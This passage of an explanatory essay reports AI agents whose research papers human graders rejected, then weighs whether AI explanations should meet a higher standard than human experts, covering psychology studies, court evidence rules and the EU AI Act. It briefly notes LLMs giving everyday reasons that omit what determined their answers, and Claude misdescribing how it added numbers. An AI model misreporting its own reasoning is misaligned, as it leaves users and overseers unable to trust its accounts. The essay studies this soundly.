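The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their main objection was that the evidence didn't support the conclusions. In the project on tables, the agent looked inside the model for signals that the data had changed. It tried a handful, none worked, and it concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In the project on personas, the agent tested character traits that appeared hand-picked, with little justification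 for the choice. The graders also found little new in either paper and complained that the writing was almost impenetrable.

The agents had received much of this criticism before they finished. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, one of which pointed out that six failed statistics don't show that nothing could work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a better experiment or a different approach. Both had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

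Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the work and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they acknowledge. However, a second attempt at the project on tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Both models have since had successors.

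The AI reviewers came closer to the human verdict than the agents' own decisions did. The reviewer built into the agents' software never recommended acceptance, though it mostly rated the papers weak rejects and the human graders were harsher. An agent that took these reviews more seriously might do better research. But since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether that reviewer recognises good work or would have rejected any paper it was given.

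## Whether AI should meet a higher standard than human experts

Lenat and Marcus admit that their standard for explanation is higher than the one people usually hold each other to. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can't trace her advice back to first principles, and neither can a physicist who relies on another laboratory's result. Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to demand this of a machine. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to attack it:

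1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, people who think that opaque AI should be more transparent are mistaken.
3. Therefore, they are mistaken.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) give the main defence of this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They support a legal right to explanations of automated decisions but think many proposals would require the wrong kind. A judge explains a sentence by saying which facts she considered and how much they mattered, not by describing what her neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett says that explanations like hers, in terms of beliefs and aims, take the intentional stance, while explanations of how the parts work take the design stance.

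Zerilli and colleagues think that something like the judge's explanation should usually be enough for a machine too. For example, a car insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They criticise a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee opposed using any AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Judges and doctors don't meet that standard. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

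### How well people know their own reasons

The first premise relies on evidence that people often misreport why they did something. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

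Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only read about an experiment often gave the same explanations as the people who had taken part, even when those explanations were wrong. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what influences people, rather than by observing their own thinking. Claude may have done something similar when it claimed to have added two numbers by the method taught in school.

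In 2005, Petter Johansson and others showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed immediately in only about 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Choosing between identical stockings is very different from diagnosing an illness, though. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair and may have favoured the last one they looked at. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thinking much more reliably while solving a problem than afterwards. A doctor who rules out diseases one by one can probably describe that process fairly well.

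There is less research on experts, and it mostly tests their explanations indirectly:

- **Stockbrokers.** In 1972, Paul Slovic and others worked out how much various figures had influenced 13 brokers' ratings of shares, then compared this with what the brokers said. The more experienced brokers tended to describe their own judgments less accurately, but 13 people are too few to establish this.
- **Magistrates.** In 2003, Mandeep Dhami reported on more than 300 bail hearings in two London courts. A simple rule based on what the prosecution, the police and earlier courts had wanted predicted most of the decisions, although magistrates are supposed to weigh many facts about the case. The prosecution and police may have considered those facts themselves, so the magistrates' reasons weren't necessarily false.
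- **Fingerprint examiners.** In 2006, Itiel Dror and others gave five examiners prints that each had judged a match years before. They said the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity and asked the examiners to ignore this. Four of the five no longer called them a match.

Phillips and colleagues, who wrote NIST's four principles for explainable AI, also reviewed research on how well people meet them:

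| Principle | What the research suggests about people |
|---|---|
| Explanation | They can give many kinds, but having to explain a judgment can make it less accurate |
| Meaningful | Forensic scientists' explanations often mislead or confuse jurors |
| Explanation accuracy | They often invent reasons without realising it |
| Knowledge limits | They estimate their general ability poorly, but have some sense of whether a particular answer is right |

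Some of this evidence is weaker than the review implies. The review mentions brain activity that precedes a conscious decision by up to ten seconds. In the best-known experiment of this kind, people chose which of two buttons to press, and the activity predicted their choice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the decision may therefore have come after that activity.

The research shows that asking experts for their reasons is an unreliable way to find out how they reached a decision. But the first premise also requires AI to be no worse, and the research doesn't establish that. Tests on LLMs measure how often an explanation mentions a planted hint, while the studies of people used different tasks and measures, so the error rates for LLMs and people aren't comparable.

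### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People's opacity causes less concern than AI's, which is puzzling if people are so hard to understand. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), suggest that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Psychologists already knew that people tend to think they understand everyday devices until they have to explain how the devices work.

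Bonezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Participants considered how either a person or an algorithm judged a defendant's risk of reoffending, assessed a video job interview, or diagnosed a disease from a scan. They rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7, and half first explained it in detail.

| Decision-maker | Average rating before explaining | Average rating after explaining |
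|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

The two columns come from different people. Having to explain the process reduced the gap in perceived understanding between judge and algorithm from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters a gap of 0.80 remained, so by the participants' own judgment, their greater sense of understanding was not entirely an illusion.

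The researchers think that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another person does the same. To test this, they told some participants that predicting reoffending is easy and others that it is very hard. After trying to explain the judge's process, those told it was easy lowered their rating of how well they understood the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those told it was hard. The two groups did not differ significantly for the algorithm. In another experiment, listing how they differed from a radiologist made participants less overconfident about the radiologist but not about an algorithm.

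This may explain why people demand more explanation from machines, but it doesn't make the demand wrong. The participants were laypeople rating their own understanding, and the experiments didn't measure how transparent any judge or algorithm was. The demand could also be justified even if it arose for a bad reason.

### Whether equal opacity justifies equal treatment

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think a higher standard for machines is justified in two kinds of situation. In the first, something goes wrong because of the machine's design. Their example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A program had pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. From the intentional stance, the program "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation omits the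 design's reliance on a single sensor, which is what engineers most need to know about. People can inspect and change a program's design much more easily than a pilot's brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think people have a greater responsibility to do so.

The example justifies demanding technical details from manufacturers, but it doesn't show that every patient or loan applicant needs them. Boeing's program also differed from an LLM because investigators could find the design fault by studying the system. An LLM's developers have all its numbers and still can't tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

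In the second kind of situation, a program's decisions have no accurate explanation in everyday terms. For instance, an image classifier might detect dogs partly from a complicated product of powers and roots of several pixels' colour values. Nobody could restate that formula as a belief about dogs. A simpler explanation might be wrong, and users could not check it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people would have to rely on a technical explanation.

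This is a good reason to distrust the simple explanation, but a weaker reason to demand the technical one, because seeing the formula wouldn't help most users decide whether to trust the answer. A radiologist may also be unable to say exactly why a shadow looks suspicious. The problem with LLMs is different. They readily give reasons in everyday language, but those reasons may omit what determined the answer.

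Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are fairly similar across people, so we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, goals and design. A biased recruiter will usually discriminate in familiar ways, but a program may discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to check for. Hill also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's extreme example of an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. Nothing in human psychology would lead a person to choose that, however poorly they could explain their other decisions.

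Lenat and Marcus cite an early example of such instability from a 2023 study by Chen and others. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March of that year and only 2.4% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The model had apparently switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", so it may never have been able to tell primes from other numbers. Still, a colleague whose answers changed that much in three months would cause alarm, and the model's users had no warning.

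Hill overstates how safe human opacity is, because people have started wars for reasons they misreported or didn't understand. But his argument requires only that human errors be more familiar and usually more limited, which is a strong reason to treat AI differently. It is less clear that AI should therefore explain itself better, since people could also respond to unfamiliar errors by testing a system more thoroughly or restricting its use. Hill also warns that a plausible explanation could hide a dangerous process, so the transparency he wants would have to reveal the process itself, which is more than people can offer.

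Uwe Peters, another philosopher, argues that people's explanations of their decisions can influence how they decide later, an effect that explanations of AI decisions don't have. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a reason to act on her stated criterion in future. Even if it wasn't her real reason the first time, it may become her real reason later. Peters cites follow-up studies of the swapped photographs, in which people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In a similar study of political opinions, the changed views lasted at least a week.

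Developers often use a separate program to explain an opaque one. If the opaque program predicts reoffending from ethnicity but the second program reports that the first used age, the report does not affect the next prediction. The error continues until a person finds and corrects it.

Peters's argument helps with predicting an expert's later decisions, but not with finding out why she made the first one. An applicant rejected out of prejudice gains nothing if the recruiter later applies her invented criterion consistently, and that consistency could make the prejudice harder to detect. Her consistency also depends on somebody noticing when she departs from her stated reasons. Peters accepts that human explanations aren't always more accurate than AI explanations, and he knows of no study that compares how well the two predict later decisions.

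His contrast is also less sharp for LLMs, because their earlier statements remain in the conversation and influence what they write next. But a new conversation normally starts without those statements, so giving a reason to one patient doesn't commit the model to applying it to the next.

### Scale, accountability and inspection

One argument for holding AI to a higher standard is that a single program can make decisions about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court or a head of government can too, and that anyone with so much influence should meet a high standard. Their reply is consistent, but it concedes much of the argument in practice, because a widely used general AI would have to meet the standard for a supreme court rather than the one for a local doctor.

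Scale also affects how errors combine. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and their recruiters make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program and it always gives the same verdict on an applicant, the chance is 20%. Suitable applicants receive an average of two wrong rejections each in both cases, but with the shared program all the rejections fall on the same fifth of them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this kind of systematic exclusion is what makes arbitrary decisions by algorithms a distinctive moral problem. An explanation would help a rejected applicant identify the mistake, though it might help more if employers used different programs.

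Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that society can punish a negligent expert but not a program. They answer that punishment is needed to counter bad motives, which machines don't have. But the companies that build and use the machines have motives, such as saving money on testing. Penalties for those companies would work only if outsiders could discover that a program was at fault.

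The strongest case for a higher standard may be that programs are easier to examine than people. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can give a program the same job application a thousand times and change only the applicant's name, whereas a recruiter would remember the application. Günther and Kasirzadeh also note that people's right to privacy may limit how far anyone can examine their minds, but doesn't protect a machine.

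This kind of inspection requires access to the program, but not an explanation from it. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years partly because an algorithm estimated that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the company that developed the algorithm kept its method secret, but the state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016. That secrecy differed from the opacity of a human mind because the company could have disclosed its method and chose not to.

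### How American courts would test AI evidence

American federal courts already have a standard for human experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness with suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an expert opinion. The party calling the witness must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
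- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Rule 702 also covers an expert's use of AI to reach her opinion. The difficulty arises when a party presents AI output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the American law firm Proskauer, mentions another of the committee's examples, an AI report that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

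The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to such output, which follows the principle that Zerilli and colleagues defend. The latest draft goes further. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

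The additional expert makes up for the fact that, as the committee points out, lawyers can't cross-examine an AI process under oath as they can a human expert. A chatbot could answer a lawyer's questions, but its answers might be no more faithful than its original explanation. Neither rule requires a chain of reasons back to first principles. Good test results might establish that a method is reliable, but the fourth requirement also calls for evidence that it worked properly in the case at hand.

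Rule 707 is still a proposal. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no existing problem that needed a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

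In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft rule and decided to study it further instead of recommending it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that it will be more than three years before any version can take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary.

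### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, for example in recruitment, education or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

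This is much closer to a judge's reasons than to Lenat and Marcus's chain of first principles. It is still a double standard in one sense, because the article gives no such right to someone rejected by a recruiter who didn't use AI. The article also leaves out most AI for medical diagnosis, which is on a different list of high-risk systems, but it covers systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

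Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for the systems it covers until 2 December 2027. The article is in a separate chapter from those duties, so its starting date appears not to have changed. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were also postponed, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.
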